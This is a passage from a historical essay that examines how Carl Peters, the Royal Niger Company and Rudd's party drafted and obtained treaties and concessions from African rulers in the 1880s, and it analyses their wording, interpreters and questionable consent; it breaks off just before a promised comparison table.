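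By asking to camp, Peters acknowledged the chief's authority over the land, and the chief would have had no reason to think that his guests meant to end it. The rumours were useful because Peters had almost no armed force. A chief who believed them had reason both to want Peters as an ally and to be wary of refusing him. The flag, speech and volleys came after the chief had made his mark, so they could not have influenced his decision, but they gave Peters a public act of possession to report in Berlin.

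In Nguru the routine also included blood brotherhood. Kurtze prints two treaties that Peters made there with a chief called Mafungu Biniani. On 23 November, after the brotherhood ceremony, Mafungu ceded his land for ever. According to the document for the following evening, he now "feels the need" for a closer bond with his blood brother. He therefore recognises the Society as sole overlord of himself and his people, and promises labour and armed followers on request. In return Peters promises friendship, and protection as far as his strength allows. The treaty went beyond brotherhood, which binds two men to each other, and made Mafungu a subject of Peters's Society. Mafungu could easily have thought that it only confirmed the friendship made the day before.

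### The treaty with Mangungu

The best-known treaty is with Mangungu of Msovero, in Usagara. *Sultan Mangungu*, a page on the Tanzanian reference website nTZ, quotes the treaty's main terms in English from a map guide to the country. In this "Treaty of Eternal Friendship", Mangungu offers his territory "with all its civil and public appartenances" to Peters, as the Society's representative, for "exclusive and universal utilization for German colonisation". Peters declares his "willingness to take over the territory", and the closing term is that the contract is valid for all time.

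The Nguru treaty of 23 November shows what Peters meant by phrases such as "civil and public" in Mangungu's treaty. In the Nguru treaty, Mafungu ceded the rights that constituted sovereignty under German law, together with private ownership of the land. These included the sole right to use soil, forests and rivers, to bring in settlers, to set up courts and to levy taxes. Mangungu's treaty therefore combined a cession of sovereignty with a transfer of land, although its title described neither.

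In the quoted terms, Peters undertakes only to accept the gift, and the verb "offers" presents the transfer as Mangungu's idea. The treaty of 4 December with Muinin Sagara, another Usagara chief, is similar. It is also described as a treaty of eternal friendship. Muinin Sagara grants the exclusive right to bring colonists to Usagara, and Peters promises in exchange to use that right.

Other chiefs got more on paper. Mafungu was to receive an annual payment in cattle and trade goods, but the treaty does not include the amount, which was agreed orally. Muinin Sagara got gifts and the promise of more, a guarantee of his private property, a hereditary title for his family, and a promise that the Society would try to stop slavers from carrying people off. Both men also received promises of protection, though Peters himself needed rescuing thirteen days after he made that promise to Muinin Sagara.

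**Language and interpreter.** According to the introduction to *Royal Patent of Patronage for Carl Peters’ Society for German Colonization* in German History in Documents and Images, the treaties were in German and the chiefs signed with crosses. The three texts that Kurtze prints name the interpreter as Ramassan, or Ramassani, and he probably interpreted at Msovero too. The treaties of 23 November and 4 December contain a declaration that he conveyed the terms word for word, but the treaty of 24 November, which made the Society Mafungu's overlord, does not. Ramassan signed the December treaty with a mark instead of his name. He very likely could not read the document whose translation he was vouching for, so he can only have translated what Peters or a companion told him it contained. The other witnesses on the German side were Peters's three companions and the expedition's servants, one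 of whom was Ramassan's brother.

The nTZ page goes further, claiming that armed soldiers surrounded the chiefs while interpreters gave a completely false version of what was being said. It cites no evidence for either claim, and the expedition consisted of four Germans with hired porters, servants and interpreters. The interpreters may have deliberately mistranslated, but even an honest one would have struggled to explain rights that the Nguru and Usagara texts define in terms of German constitutional law.

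Mangungu's treaty treats him as a sultan free to dispose of Msovero. But the treaty of 4 December calls Muinin Sagara "sole and absolute lord of all Usagara", which included Msovero. Both men could not have been sovereign there, so at least one of them ceded sovereignty he did not have. Peters took both treaties home, and the German government accepted them.

The claim to Nguru was similarly inflated, in a single day. On 23 November Mafungu ceded Quaniani Quatunge, "in Nguru", to the Society, which was described as mistress of Useguha in that treaty but as mistress of Useguha and Nguru in the heading of the next day's. In this way ten chiefs, in a region of dozens of small chiefdoms, were treated as having signed away about 140,000 square kilometres, though the caravan had walked only one route through it. The average for each chief was an area about the size of Northern Ireland.

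### Why the treaties denied Zanzibar's claim

Many of these chiefdoms were under the loose control of Sultan Barghash of Zanzibar, which put Peters's claims at risk. If the chiefs were Barghash's subjects, then under the principle of suzerainty they had no right to cede their territory. Britain, which had long had influence at Barghash's court, could object on that basis.

Peters therefore had chiefs deny Zanzibar's sovereignty. *Europe and Africa*, a diplomatic history that cites the published British state papers, describes the signatories as willing to swear that Barghash had no sovereignty over them or their lands. None of the three treaties in Kurtze's appendix mentions Zanzibar, but they assert the chiefs' own sovereignty in general terms. Mafungu's land belongs to him "without contradiction" as sole sovereign, and Muinin Sagara acts by his "absolute and unlimited" power. These phrases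 are little evidence of the politics of Usagara, because a chief who did pay tribute to Zanzibar or obey it would have needed to follow the German closely to notice that he was denying it.

### What Peters and his companions believed

Nothing in Jühlke's conduct suggests that he doubted the treaties. He witnessed all three that Kurtze prints, and he made more between May and July 1885.

Pfeil had more reason to disparage the treaties. He fell out badly with Peters, reportedly even firing a revolver at him during the march, and later published his own account of the expedition. Hagen's *Peters und Pfeil, die Begründer von Deutsch-Ostafrika* examines that account in detail and describes a quarrel over credit. Pfeil insisted that he had the idea of going to Usagara, that the members of the expedition were equal partners, and that the treaties named Peters only because one man had to represent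 the Society. He would have had little reason to claim a share in treaties he thought worthless, although by then he also had a reputation to protect.

The plainest admission comes from Peters, whom critics in Germany accused of annexing territory by fraud and by exploiting African ignorance. He later replied that he had known perfectly well in 1884 that taking territory by such agreements was always "a fiction". He said that nearly all colonising peoples had founded their claims against natives in this way, and that the essential part would be the negotiations in Europe. Ba takes these words from a French volume of 1945, so they are a second-hand translation, and Peters may have wanted to look more calculating than he had been. But they fit what he did, since he spent about three days on each chief and began lobbying the Foreign Office as soon as he reached Berlin.

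### From treaties to protectorate

On 29 December, a representative of the Society met Heinrich von Kusserow, who handled colonial business at the Foreign Office, and asked for protection. Kusserow waited for a fuller report. Peters was back in Berlin by early February 1885, and on 8 February, with no decision expected soon, he ordered his subordinates in Africa to annex more territory.

Kusserow sent Bismarck a detailed memorandum on 15 February. Bismarck consulted his consul general in Zanzibar, met Kusserow a few times and decided on 24 February to establish a protectorate. In October he had refused to support the expedition, but Peters now presented him with land already claimed and a society that promised to run it at minimal expense. Colonial policy had also helped Bismarck's allies in the autumn elections, and a few weeks before the decision he had written that "the position of the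 Government within Germany largely depends on its success". Britain had told him that its interests lay mainly on the island of Zanzibar, and it needed German support over its occupation of Egypt.

The emperor signed the charter on 27 February, the day after the Berlin Conference closed. Kurtze thinks Bismarck held it back to avoid offending the delegates, who had discussed Africa for months without hearing of an East African claim. Newspapers close to the government ignored the charter until the official gazette printed it on 3 March.

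Meritt (2009), in *Bismarck and the German Interest in East Africa, 1884–1885*, notes that the Foreign Ministry drafted the charter under Bismarck's supervision, and puts the area at about 60,000 square miles. The charter is barely a page long. It states that the rulers of Usagara, Nguru, Useguha and Ukami have ceded their territories to the Society with sovereign rights, and that these territories lie west of the Sultan's empire and outside the authority of other powers. The emperor accepts supremacy over them. The Society must remain German and accept government supervision. In return, it may exercise "all rights stemming out of the treaties", including jurisdiction over Africans and over any Europeans who settle there.

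The charter listed none of those rights except jurisdiction. They depended on the treaties, so the rights to taxes, courts, mines and armed force that Peters had written into Muinin Sagara's agreement became the lawful powers of a German company. Jurists argued for years over whether the company derived its sovereignty from the emperor or from the chiefs. Kurtze calls the argument academic, because the government took the powers back in 1890 regardless of the answer.

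### The Sultan's protest and the warships

Barghash protested to Germany on 27 April 1885 that all four districts were his, and on 11 May he complained to Britain through its representative in Zanzibar, Sir John Kirk. According to *Europe and Africa*, Bismarck took the treaties at face value. He answered that Germany was infringing no valid right of Zanzibar's and was only establishing posts to protect trade, as the Berlin agreement entitled any power to do. But the German charter conferred sovereignty, and the Berlin rules on new occupations did not apply inland. In July Bismarck told Peters that the company "should take what it feels confident to take", and that the government would see later what it could support.

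Barghash sent troops into the disputed districts. On 7 August five German warships entered Zanzibar harbour (Ba gives eight, under Admiral Knorr, perhaps counting later arrivals). The Sultan could not resist them without British support, so he withdrew his troops and formally recognised every German claim on the mainland. Bismarck had been satisfied with the chiefs' statements that Barghash had no rights there, but Germany still wanted the Sultan's own signature and used the warships to get it.

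In October 1886 Britain and Germany agreed between themselves to leave the Sultan his islands and a coastal strip ten nautical miles deep, and they divided the interior behind it into British and German spheres of influence.

The company still needed the ports. In April 1888 it obtained the right to administer the southern part of the strip from Barghash's successor, Khalifa, in an agreement that Kurtze also prints. The agreement was for fifty years, kept the Sultan's flag flying and guaranteed him customs revenue. The parties signed two copies in Arabic and two in English, and agreed that the English text would prevail if the two versions differed.

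## The printed treaty forms of the Niger companies

A British trading company on the Niger printed its treaties in advance, with blanks for the place, date and payment. George Goldie, a former army officer whose family had an interest in the river trade, merged the British firms there in 1879 and turned them into the National African Company in 1882. The firms bought palm oil, whose price in Europe was falling. Ingimundarson (2022) argues in *Renting out the Empire*, a history of the company, that Goldie wanted political power only as a means to a monopoly. His model was the British North Borneo Company, which had bought rights of government from two sultans and then obtained a royal charter to exercise them. Goldie therefore needed treaties that granted powers of government as well as permission to trade.

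The Foreign Office helped him to get them, mainly because it was short of money. In July 1884 it made the company's chief agent, David McIntosh, an unpaid British vice-consul. Officially, he was to help Consul Hewett make protection treaties for the Crown, but he made treaties for his employer first. *Sir George Goldie and the Making of Nigeria* (Flint, 1960) describes how Hewett found these in place when he arrived and added an article to his own treaties on the Niger. Under this article, each chief's existing agreement with the company would regulate permission to trade in his territory. A chief who accepted the Queen's protection therefore also confirmed the company's power to exclude the other traders who bought from him.

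### Form 5 and Form 10

The forms of 1884 were short. The chiefs ceded "the whole of our territory" to the company for ever, and the company promised not to interfere with native laws. The company received a charter in 1886 and became the Royal Niger Company. It then used longer forms, which the Foreign Office librarian later published with numbers.

Form 5 is a good example. Hertslet printed its opening in *Form No. 5*, and *Sample of a Native Treaty* gives the full wording. The chiefs, "with the view of bettering the condition of our country and people", cede their whole territory for ever. They give the company "full power to settle all native disputes arising from any cause whatever" and promise not to go to war without its permission. They acknowledge that it may mine, farm and build anywhere. They also agree to have no dealings with "any strangers or foreigners" except through the company,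 which meant that people who lived by selling palm oil would have only one buyer.

The company's promises are looser. It will respect native laws and customs as far as "order and good government" allow, protect the chiefs against "neighbouring aggressive tribes", and pay landowners "a reasonable amount" for any land it needs. It will also pay the chiefs in "native value", which probably meant goods valued at local prices, but the form leaves the amount blank.

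*Form No. 10* uses numbered articles and tighter legal language. It defines the company to include "their assigns, for ever", so that the company could transfer its rights to a buyer or the Crown without asking the chiefs again. It also moves the promise to pay "private landowners", which is separate and further down in Form 5, into the article that cedes the territory, where it qualifies the cession. Both forms distinguish government, which the chiefs hand over at once, from the soil, which the company must buy piece by piece. But in much of the lower Niger a clan as a whole held the ultimate right to land, and neither form's wording settled whom the company would have to pay.

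Form 5 ends with two printed statements. In one, the witnesses attest that the chiefs made their crosses "of their own free will and consent". In the other, the interpreter declares that he explained the agreement "truly and faithfully" and that the chiefs "understood its meaning". The company printed the interpreter's declaration before anyone had explained the agreement to a chief, and the wording is the same whether he spent a day on the terms or five minutes. The declaration is therefore very weak evidence of consent.

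### How many treaties, and how much bargaining

The schedule to the company's charter, as printed in The London Gazette, lists thirty-seven treaties by date, without naming places or rulers. Thirty-six of them date from between 20 August and 2 November 1884, and the last of these came thirteen days before the Berlin Conference opened. Eight are from three days in October. Ingimundarson credits McIntosh with twenty-one treaties in 1884, so either other agents made the rest or the two sources count treaties differently.

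By 1889 the company had 209 treaties between the sea and Lokoja, where the Niger meets the Benue. In July 1896 its chairman told shareholders that it had more than 400 political treaties. According to Hansard, when Sir Charles Dilke quoted that figure in the Commons, the government replied that Hertslet's published collection listed over 340. Three years later, Hansard records, the chancellor of the exchequer, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, said only that there were "many hundreds". The totals are compatible because the company kept adding treaties, but they are a poor guide to the area covered, since in some villages its agents made as many as fifty treaties with small groups that each claimed to be independent.

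A uniform text implies that the parties did not negotiate most of the terms. An agent could choose which form to use, describe the boundaries and fill in the payment, but the company had already decided what the chiefs would give up. The payments were small. Flint puts the subsidies under the 209 treaties at £1,284 7s. a year, or about £6 a treaty, which is about a third of the £18 a year that a private in the company's constabulary earned.

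Rulers who were strong enough to refuse got different terms. On the coast, Jaja of Opobo and others had already made Hewett drop the free-trade clause from his protection treaties. The emir of Nupe, who commanded a large cavalry force on the middle Niger and regarded himself as the traders' protector, refused to sign a treaty of cession. In March 1885 McIntosh settled for a commercial agreement that gave the company "entire charge of all trading interests in the country" but required the company to let others trade on equitable terms. The company was soon paying the emir £2,000 a year, more than it paid all the lower-river chiefs combined.

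Some smaller chiefs signed a form because they wanted an ally against their neighbours, and others because they hoped a buyer on their own riverbank would pay better than the coastal middlemen. The *attah*, or king, of Idah later said he had expected to "become fat" on his treaty but had instead "shrunk up and become dry".

### The agreements with Sokoto and Gwandu

Nupe belonged to the Sokoto Caliphate, a Muslim empire of largely self-governing emirates. The sultan of Sokoto headed it, and the emir of Gwandu, whom the treaties call the king of Gandu, was overlord of its western part. Goldie reasoned that an overlord might cede what his vassals would not, so he sent Joseph Thomson to both courts. Thomson obtained two agreements in June 1885, and the company produced two more in 1890.

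| | Form 5 | Sokoto, 1885 | Sokoto and Gwandu, 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | The whole territory, for ever | "Entire rights" to the banks of the Benue and its tributaries, as far inland as the company wished | No new grant; the 1885 treaties confirmed |
| Power over the inhabitants | Settlement of all disputes; a veto on war | None named | None |
| Power over foreigners | All dealings with them to pass through the company | The only foreign company allowed to trade or mine; sole channel for foreigners coming by river | Full jurisdiction and the right to tax them |
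| Payment | An amount filled in by hand | 3,000 bags of cowries a year, then worth about £1,500 | None |

The Gwandu agreement of 1885 covered the banks of the Niger for ten hours' journey inland, "or such other distance as they may desire". Read literally, the land clauses in the two 1885 texts let the company take as much of the caliphate as it liked. Goldie read them as making the company ruler of the river emirates. But every other clause concerns foreigners: who may trade, who may mine, and through whom strangers may approach the sultan. A Muslim ruler could grant all of these rights to a favoured merchant without losing any sovereignty. The subsidy would not have suggested a loss of sovereignty either. The Sokoto historian Alhaji Junaidu used a Hausa word for it that can mean a gift from an inferior to a superior.

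The clearest reaction from inside the caliphate comes from Nupe. In September 1889 Major Claude Macdonald, whom the British government had sent to investigate the company, read the Gwandu agreement to the emir, Maliki, and his chief minister. They had never heard of it. Maliki called the idea absurd and asked whether Queen Victoria would hand Lagos to the French without telling the people who lived there. He did agree that he had given the company charge of trade, and he eventually agreed that the company could levy duties on that trade.

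Macdonald nevertheless concluded that the Gwandu agreement was genuine and made the company the legal ruler of Nupe. A German trader named Hoenigsberg had claimed that Nupe was independent and that the company therefore could not tax goods in transit to it. The company had deported him, and he had no valid claim to compensation under Macdonald's reading of the treaties. But Macdonald never went to Gwandu or Sokoto to ask the two rulers what they had meant.

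For the 1890 agreements, the company sent David Ashford King, a Sierra Leonean employee, who brought back two identically worded papers described as literal translations from Arabic. They granted "full and complete power and jurisdiction over all foreigners". Neither King nor the two rulers had signed them, though both rulers could write, and the Sokoto paper lacked the chancery's seal. Flint doubts that the London office forged them, because a forger would have added signatures. He thinks it more likely that the company told King to get treaties as best he could and meant to blame him if anyone exposed them.

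In 1894 another agent, William Wallace, obtained properly signed and sealed versions, which again granted power only over foreigners. The government later stressed that in this treaty the sultan had recognised the company as representing the Queen. Hansard (1902) also records the government's admission that the word "assigns" appeared in none of the Sokoto treaties, although the 1885 text mentioned others with whom the company might "arrange". By 1902 the Crown had taken over the company's rights. The sultan treated the messenger who announced the transfer with indignity and answered later messages with defiance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had accepted British authority in 1894.

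### The charter and the monopoly

Goldie asked for his charter in February 1885, offering the treaties as proof that the company already had the right to govern. The lord chancellor, Lord Selborne, suspected the treaties were fraudulent. He also doubted that the chiefs had the power to sign away so much, even if they had known what they were signing. Sir Julian Pauncefote of the Foreign Office proposed that the government make its own treaties with the same rulers and then delegate limited powers to the company. In response, Goldie threatened to hand the company's treaties to the French.

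Nobody answered Selborne's objection, though it was a good one. The government's draftsman advised that delegating royal authority as Pauncefote wanted would need an act of Parliament, and so a public debate. He suggested instead "a vague and indefinite charter" that relied on the company's treaties. The Queen granted it on 10 July 1886. Its first article, in The London Gazette, authorises the company to "hold and retain the full benefit of the several cessions", and its second binds the company to keep its promises to the chiefs. A new lord chancellor remarked that the company already had the rights the charter purported to confer, and would substantially keep them if the Queen revoked it. On his view, the treaty forms were the legal basis of the company's whole administration.

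Under Article 14, nothing in the charter authorised "any monopoly of trade". Goldie had already told the Foreign Office that the company held a monopoly under its treaties and local law, and he had acted on that view before he had a charter. In June 1885 the company forbade anyone else to trade on the Niger and Benue. When the king of Onitsha let a Liverpool firm trade, the company claimed the river bank as its property, closed the wharf and blockaded the town with armed steamers.

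After 1886 the company used taxes and paperwork. A foreigner needed a £100 licence to trade and another £100 licence to sell spirits, which were practically the currency of the palm oil trade. He also had to clear customs at Akassa, at the river's mouth, with invoices in English. "Foreigner" included Africans from outside the company's territories, such as the Brass traders, who had long bought their oil upriver. Macdonald found that the company taxed these people as foreigners but tried them for crimes as natives, because its courts could sentence natives more heavily.

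The charter let the company charge its rivals for the cost of the treaties. Article 14 allowed customs duties to repay money spent on acquiring "Treaty rights". According to Hansard, a member of the Commons asked in 1889 about a circular in which the directors reportedly told shareholders that the government had recognised £250,000 of such spending and would let them levy £12,500 a year as interest. If the circular was accurate, the company could collect nearly ten times as much each year in interest on its treaty spending as it paid the chiefs of the lower Niger under the treaties.

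### What Macdonald found

Complaints from German and Liverpool traders led to Macdonald's inquiry. He travelled the two rivers between July and October 1889, interviewed almost every chief in the territories about his treaty, and reported in January 1890. He depended on the company's steamers and sometimes questioned minor chiefs in front of its officials. He also knew that rejecting a treaty might leave territory open to France or Germany. Flint therefore thinks Macdonald's adverse findings deserve more trust than his favourable ones, which seems right.

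On the lower Niger most chiefs agreed that they had signed and seemed to Macdonald to understand what they had done, though the king of Onitsha denied ever signing. Macdonald judged that the treaties there were fair and gave the company complete sovereignty. Ingimundarson concludes more harshly from Macdonald's report that the signatories were usually local notables, such as officials or heads of trading houses, who often had no right to give sovereignty away. Flint answers this kind of criticism by saying that Goldie could hardly have known the intricacies of delta politics. That excuse is weak, because the company's agents made fifty treaties in one village and so plainly knew that no single chief could speak for everyone.

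On the Benue, Macdonald found that wherever the company claimed political rights over a Muslim emirate, it had obtained them improperly. He mostly blamed the interpreters, several of whom admitted to swearing falsely that the emirs understood the treaties. One of them, W. N. Thomas, had told the emir of Bakundi that he was giving the company his country for trade, with control over who could trade there and jurisdiction over Europeans. "I was not aware that 'ceding' meant giving over the rights of government", Thomas told Macdonald, adding that he would not have dared to suggest such a thing.

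The emir of Bauchi also denied ceding political rights. McIntosh, who spoke Hausa and had made the treaty himself, insisted that the emir had understood it and wanted to grow as strong as Nupe. Macdonald thought it improbable that a powerful Muslim ruler would give two Christians his whole territory for salt worth £100, when his revenue was at least five times that.

The government kept the report secret. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons in July 1890 that it was too detailed to communicate, and gave a favourable summary of its verdict on the company's administration. The Foreign Office shelved Macdonald's proposals for loosening the monopoly, and historians could not read the report until 1952.

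### The treaties against France, and the race to Nikki

The government had a practical reason to leave the company alone. Even before Macdonald reported, officials were pressing Goldie for more treaties on the middle Niger, where France was likely to advance. In January 1890 an agent got the king of Bussa and his court to mark crosses on a treaty that, for fifty bags of cowries a year, gave the company jurisdiction over foreigners and the right to place the country under the British flag. King's unsigned papers from Sokoto and Gwandu followed in April.

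In July the company's chairman announced that these agreements gave it jurisdiction as far as the Sahara. The French ambassador was then negotiating a frontier with Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, and had no treaties to counter them. On 5 August France accepted a line from Say, on the Niger, to Lake Chad, drawn to leave the company "all that fairly belongs to the Kingdom of Sokoto". French travellers soon found that the company controlled little in the area.

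The line left Borgu, the country west of Bussa, undecided. Goldie had mistaken Bussa for Borgu's capital, but it was only one of several states there, and his treaty with it did not bind the others. In July 1894 he sent Captain Frederick Lugard to make treaties from the Niger across to Nikki, another of these states, and if possible on to the frontier of the Gold Coast. A French officer, Captain Henri Decoeur, left for Borgu the same month. Lugard had forty poorly trained soldiers and was instructed that his object was "diplomacy and not conquest". Decoeur had 290 men, about half of them trained Senegalese riflemen, and orders to leave garrisons behind.

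Lugard could travel much of the way by steamer and arrived first. A catalogue entry at the Bodleian Libraries dates his treaty with the king of Nikki to 10 November 1894. Decoeur reached the town later that month and obtained his own treaty. By the conventions of the previous decade, the earlier treaty should have settled the matter, but France disputed it and later sent troops to occupy Nikki. The Anglo-French convention of June 1898 gave Nikki to France and left Bussa to Britain.

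## The Rudd Concession: what was written and what was promised

While the chiefs of the lower Niger ended up dealing with one European company, Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, had many Europeans competing for his signature. His kingdom lay between the Limpopo and Zambezi rivers, and he claimed authority over the Shona to the north-east, whose country Europeans called Mashonaland and believed to be rich in gold. After prospectors found the Witwatersrand goldfield in the Transvaal in 1886, growing numbers of them came north to his royal town, Bulawayo. The Boers, the Dutch-speaking settlers who governed the Transvaal, wanted land, and Portugal claimed Mashonaland from the east. To the south-west, Britain had taken Bechuanaland, now Botswana, under its protection in 1885.

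Lobengula could not settle these matters alone. Some Ndebele had never accepted him as the rightful heir, and most of his indunas, the senior counsellors and commanders, did not want miners in the country. In 1887 he allowed a young prospector named Frank Johnson to look for gold in Mashonaland for £100. The indunas objected so strongly that the king held the party back for ten days. Although Johnson had the king's permission, the council tried him for three days when he returned, on charges that included spying and using a spade to look for gold. It fined him £300, a wagon, oxen and rifles, but the king reduced the fine to £100, some blankets and gunpowder.

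### The Moffat treaty

In July 1887 Pieter Grobler, an agent of the Transvaal, obtained a treaty from Lobengula, who thought it renewed his father's peace with the Boers. President Paul Kruger reportedly held that the treaty put Matabeleland under the Transvaal government's "protection and sovereignty". This alarmed Cecil Rhodes, a diamond magnate and member of the Cape parliament who wanted the country for himself. He met Sir Hercules Robinson, the British high commissioner for South Africa, on Christmas Day 1887, and Robinson promptly ordered a treaty that would keep other governments out of Matabeleland.

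Robinson's negotiator was John Moffat, the assistant commissioner in Bechuanaland, whose missionary father had been a friend of Lobengula's father. Moffat warned Lobengula that Grobler's treaty conceded far more than the king had thought. After long hesitation, Lobengula put his mark to Moffat's treaty on 11 February 1888.

The official text of Moffat's treaty, in the Colonial Office's *Lobengula treaty 1888*, is very short. It declares perpetual peace between the Queen's subjects and the Ndebele, and Lobengula promises to prevent any breach of it. He also promises to make no treaty with a foreign power, and to allow no sale or cession of any part of his country, without the "previous knowledge and sanction" of the high commissioner. Britain promises nothing in return, not even the Queen's protection, which Hewett's forms had offered to chiefs in the Niger delta.

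The text gave Robinson a veto over land sales, though later accounts often describe it as a promise never to sell land to anybody. Robinson soon became Rhodes's ally.

Sir Sidney Shippard, who administered Bechuanaland, noticed that Moffat's treaty bound only Lobengula and that no induna had signed it. He asked whether to negotiate again, but Robinson thought that would make the king suspicious. Ministers in London were content because the treaty committed them to nothing. Lord Salisbury also had to set aside Grobler's earlier treaty. Britain's convention with the Transvaal allowed the Boers to make treaties with "native tribes" to the north, so Salisbury ruled that the Ndebele were a nation rather than a tribe, although Lobengula's title in Moffat's treaty was "Ruler of the tribe known as the Amandebele".

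### The king's check on written documents

Lobengula could not read, but he knew that Europeans relied on writing. According to Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Were Lobengula and the amaNdebele tricked by the Rudd concession?*, in the 1870s he had one white resident translate his words into English or Dutch and write them down. Later he had a different resident translate the document back to him. If it matched what he had said, he made his mark, added a seal with an elephant on it and had several Europeans witness it.

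This was a good defence against a dishonest clerk. If a trader had written "the whole country" where the king had dictated "between the two rivers", the second reader would have exposed him unless the two were colluding, which was harder because Bulawayo's traders were usually rivals. But the check required a second European who was neutral and competent, and Daily Friend (2021) points out that African chiefs could not always find one.

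Having a second reader compare a document with the king's dictation could also catch only errors in wording. Two honest translators could agree on the phrase "all things necessary" without telling the king how many men, buildings and guns a gold mine might be thought to need. The check also depended on the document starting from the king's own words. Rudd drafted the concession the king signed in October 1888, Thompson altered it to suit the indunas' understanding, and Maguire reviewed it, so a second reader had no dictation to compare it with.

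### The talks at Bulawayo

Charles Rudd, Rhodes's business partner, had long experience of buying gold-bearing farms from Boers. Francis Thompson had run the compounds that housed black workers at Rhodes's diamond mines. James Rochfort Maguire was a barrister and fellow of an Oxford college who disliked almost everything about life at Bulawayo. The three men told people in Kimberley that they were going hunting. They carried a letter from Robinson introducing Rudd and Thompson as "two highly respectable gentlemen who are visiting your country". They reached the king on 21 September and gave him £100 in gold. Edward Maund, the agent of a rival London syndicate, arrived nearly three weeks later.

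The fullest account of what followed is Thompson's memoir, which Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Matabele Thompson; his role in the Rudd Concession* quotes at length. His daughter pieced much of it together from his notes. He naturally appears in it as the man who won the concession, but some of its details are damaging to him. Before he first discussed business with the king, he explained the scheme to two indunas, Lotshe and Sikombo, and "promised them gifts if they assisted us".

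Thompson told Lobengula that his party were not Boers, did not want land and asked only for the right to dig gold. They spoke in Setswana, the language of Bechuanaland, which only about half a dozen other Ndebele knew. "Fortunately the white men at Bulawayo did not understand it," Thompson wrote. The people Lobengula usually relied on to check what he was told therefore could not tell him whether Thompson was telling the truth.

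The king did have British officials to consult. In 1887 Shippard had urged him to take Moffat's advice before granting concessions to foreigners, and Moffat was back in Bulawayo by late August 1888. Moffat advised the king to deal with one powerful company instead of many small applicants. The advice was reasonable, but Moffat told Shippard that the king would probably be "unconsciously influenced by what I have said to adopt the course we desire". The historian John Galbraith thinks it has not been proven that Moffat preferred Rhodes to Maund, since both represented rich companies.

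Shippard's position is much clearer. He was an old friend of Rhodes and had once been sole executor of his will. He arrived in mid-October with sixteen policemen, warned Lobengula that the Boers meant to overrun him, and said that Rudd's backers were rich and had the Queen's support, though the government in London had not yet endorsed anyone. Hole maintains in *Rudd Concession* that Shippard's visit had "no ostensible connection" with Rhodes's plans and followed from his inquiry into Grobler's death on the Bechuanaland border that summer. That may have been its official purpose, but on 27 October Maguire wrote that Shippard and Moffat had done all they could for the party. Two days later, on his way home, Shippard told a colleague that he would like to see the Ndebele warriors "cut down by our rifles and machine guns".

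In a letter, Rhodes advised Rudd to make the king feel that the concession would work for him. He suggested a steamboat on the Zambezi, like the one Stanley had launched on the upper Congo, and the slogan "Matabeleland for the Matabele".

At the end of October about a hundred indunas met Rudd's party over two days. Charles Helm, of the London Missionary Society, interpreted. Thompson compared rival miners to two bulls in one herd, which would fight instead of looking after the cows. One induna replied that Thompson was evidently frightened of the other men, and another called him greedy. A third, Somabulana, offered part of the country. Rudd was ready to take it, but Maguire pulled him down by his coat tails. Thompson made a show of leaving and told the council they would regret losing the rifles.

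Lotshe stopped him, spoke to the king for half an hour, and then called Thompson in alone. The king feared that an army would follow the miners. Thompson asked, "Who gives a man an assegai [spear] if he expects to be attacked by ..." In Thompson's account, Lobengula thought for a few moments, then called for the "flyblown paper" to sign.

Cary (1977), in *Jameson and Lobengula 1889-90*, argues that Rhodes and Rudd knew they might have to fight Lobengula, but offered him guns because delivering them would cement the concession better than anything else. Shippard soon assured London that the Ndebele would be less dangerous with rifles than with spears, since they did not know how to shoot. He was defending an awkward shipment, but if he believed this, he had helped persuade the king to accept weapons he thought would weaken the Ndebele.

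Rudd's diary describes a much less decisive king. Lobengula sat on an old brandy case in the goat enclosure, looking hustled and anxious. For half an hour he refused to sign, saying that he would give a promise but never signed his name. Rudd had almost decided to leave when the king suddenly asked Helm for the document and made his mark. The diary is the better evidence, because Rudd wrote it at the time and gained nothing by recording the delay. Lobengula had in fact marked several agreements before, so he was either stalling or trying to limit the bargain to a spoken promise.

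### The text of 30 October

The concession is a single long paragraph. It begins with the price:

- £100 on the first day of every lunar month;
- 1,000 Martini-Henry rifles, then the British army's standard weapon, and 100,000 cartridges;
- an armed steamboat on the Zambezi or, if the king preferred, £500.

Only half of the rifles and cartridges were to be ordered at once. The rest would come when mining machinery was at work in the country, so the king had to let the miners in before he could be fully armed. According to Hansard, in March 1889 Joseph Chamberlain compared what the king was promised with what the grantees received, sole mineral rights in "a territory the size of Italy".

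Lobengula then makes the grant as king of Matabeleland, Mashonaland "and other adjoining territories". The hunter Frederick Selous, who knew the region well, had written that some Shona communities paid Lobengula tribute but that many others were in no way subject to him. The king lost nothing by claiming the wide title, and it gave Rhodes an argument against Portugal. Like the rulers who signed Peters's treaties in Usagara, Lobengula was granting rights over places he did not govern.

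Lobengula also acts in the concession "with the consent of my council of indunas", though none of them signed. In Thompson's account, the council had offered only part of the country before the king decided with Lotshe and Thompson. Helm nevertheless certified that he had "fully interpreted and explained" the document to the king and full council, in keeping with Ndebele custom. South African History Online prints his certificate below the text. Helm did go over the terms with Lobengula several times, so his statement deserves more weight than the pre-printed declarations on the Niger forms. The only other witness was Rudd's wagon driver.

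The concession gives the grantees "complete and exclusive charge over all metals and minerals" in the king's dominions. Like the Niger company's Form 10, it extends the grant to "assigns", so strangers could acquire it. Thompson had told the king that the three visitors were brothers, and that a fourth, bigger brother, Rhodes, was looking after the house at home. Zimbabwe Field Guide notes that by May 1889 the concession belonged to a company, the Central Search Association.

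The concession next gives the grantees "full power to do all things that they may deem necessary" to obtain the minerals. An earlier concession shows how unusual this was. In November 1887 Lobengula had let a party led by Joseph Wood mine between two rivers for ninety-nine years. That agreement listed what the miners could use: water, timber, roads, grazing, and buildings for machinery and labourers. The list was generous, but the king could have objected to anything outside it. Rudd's text has no such list and lets the grantees decide what is necessary.

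The concession also let Rudd's party take "all necessary and lawful steps" to exclude anyone else seeking land or minerals, and it required the king to help them. It gave them no land, but it barred him from granting land or mining rights to anyone else without their consent. Together with the Moffat treaty, it meant that he needed permission from Rhodes's partners or from Rhodes's friend Robinson for almost any agreement with outsiders.

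The grant has no end date. It lapses if the £100 is three months overdue, but it sets no such penalty if the rifles never arrive, nobody mines anything, or the miners break Ndebele law. It excludes an older concession at Tati, on the southern border. It does not mention that on 14 July, also with Helm as interpreter, Lobengula had granted the trader Thomas Leask and his partners the "sole right to dig for gold and other minerals" in return for half the proceeds.

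### What Rudd promised aloud

Before the king signed, Rudd's party made several promises that the document did not include. Helm described them in a letter to his society's directors on 29 March 1889. The table compares them with the written terms.

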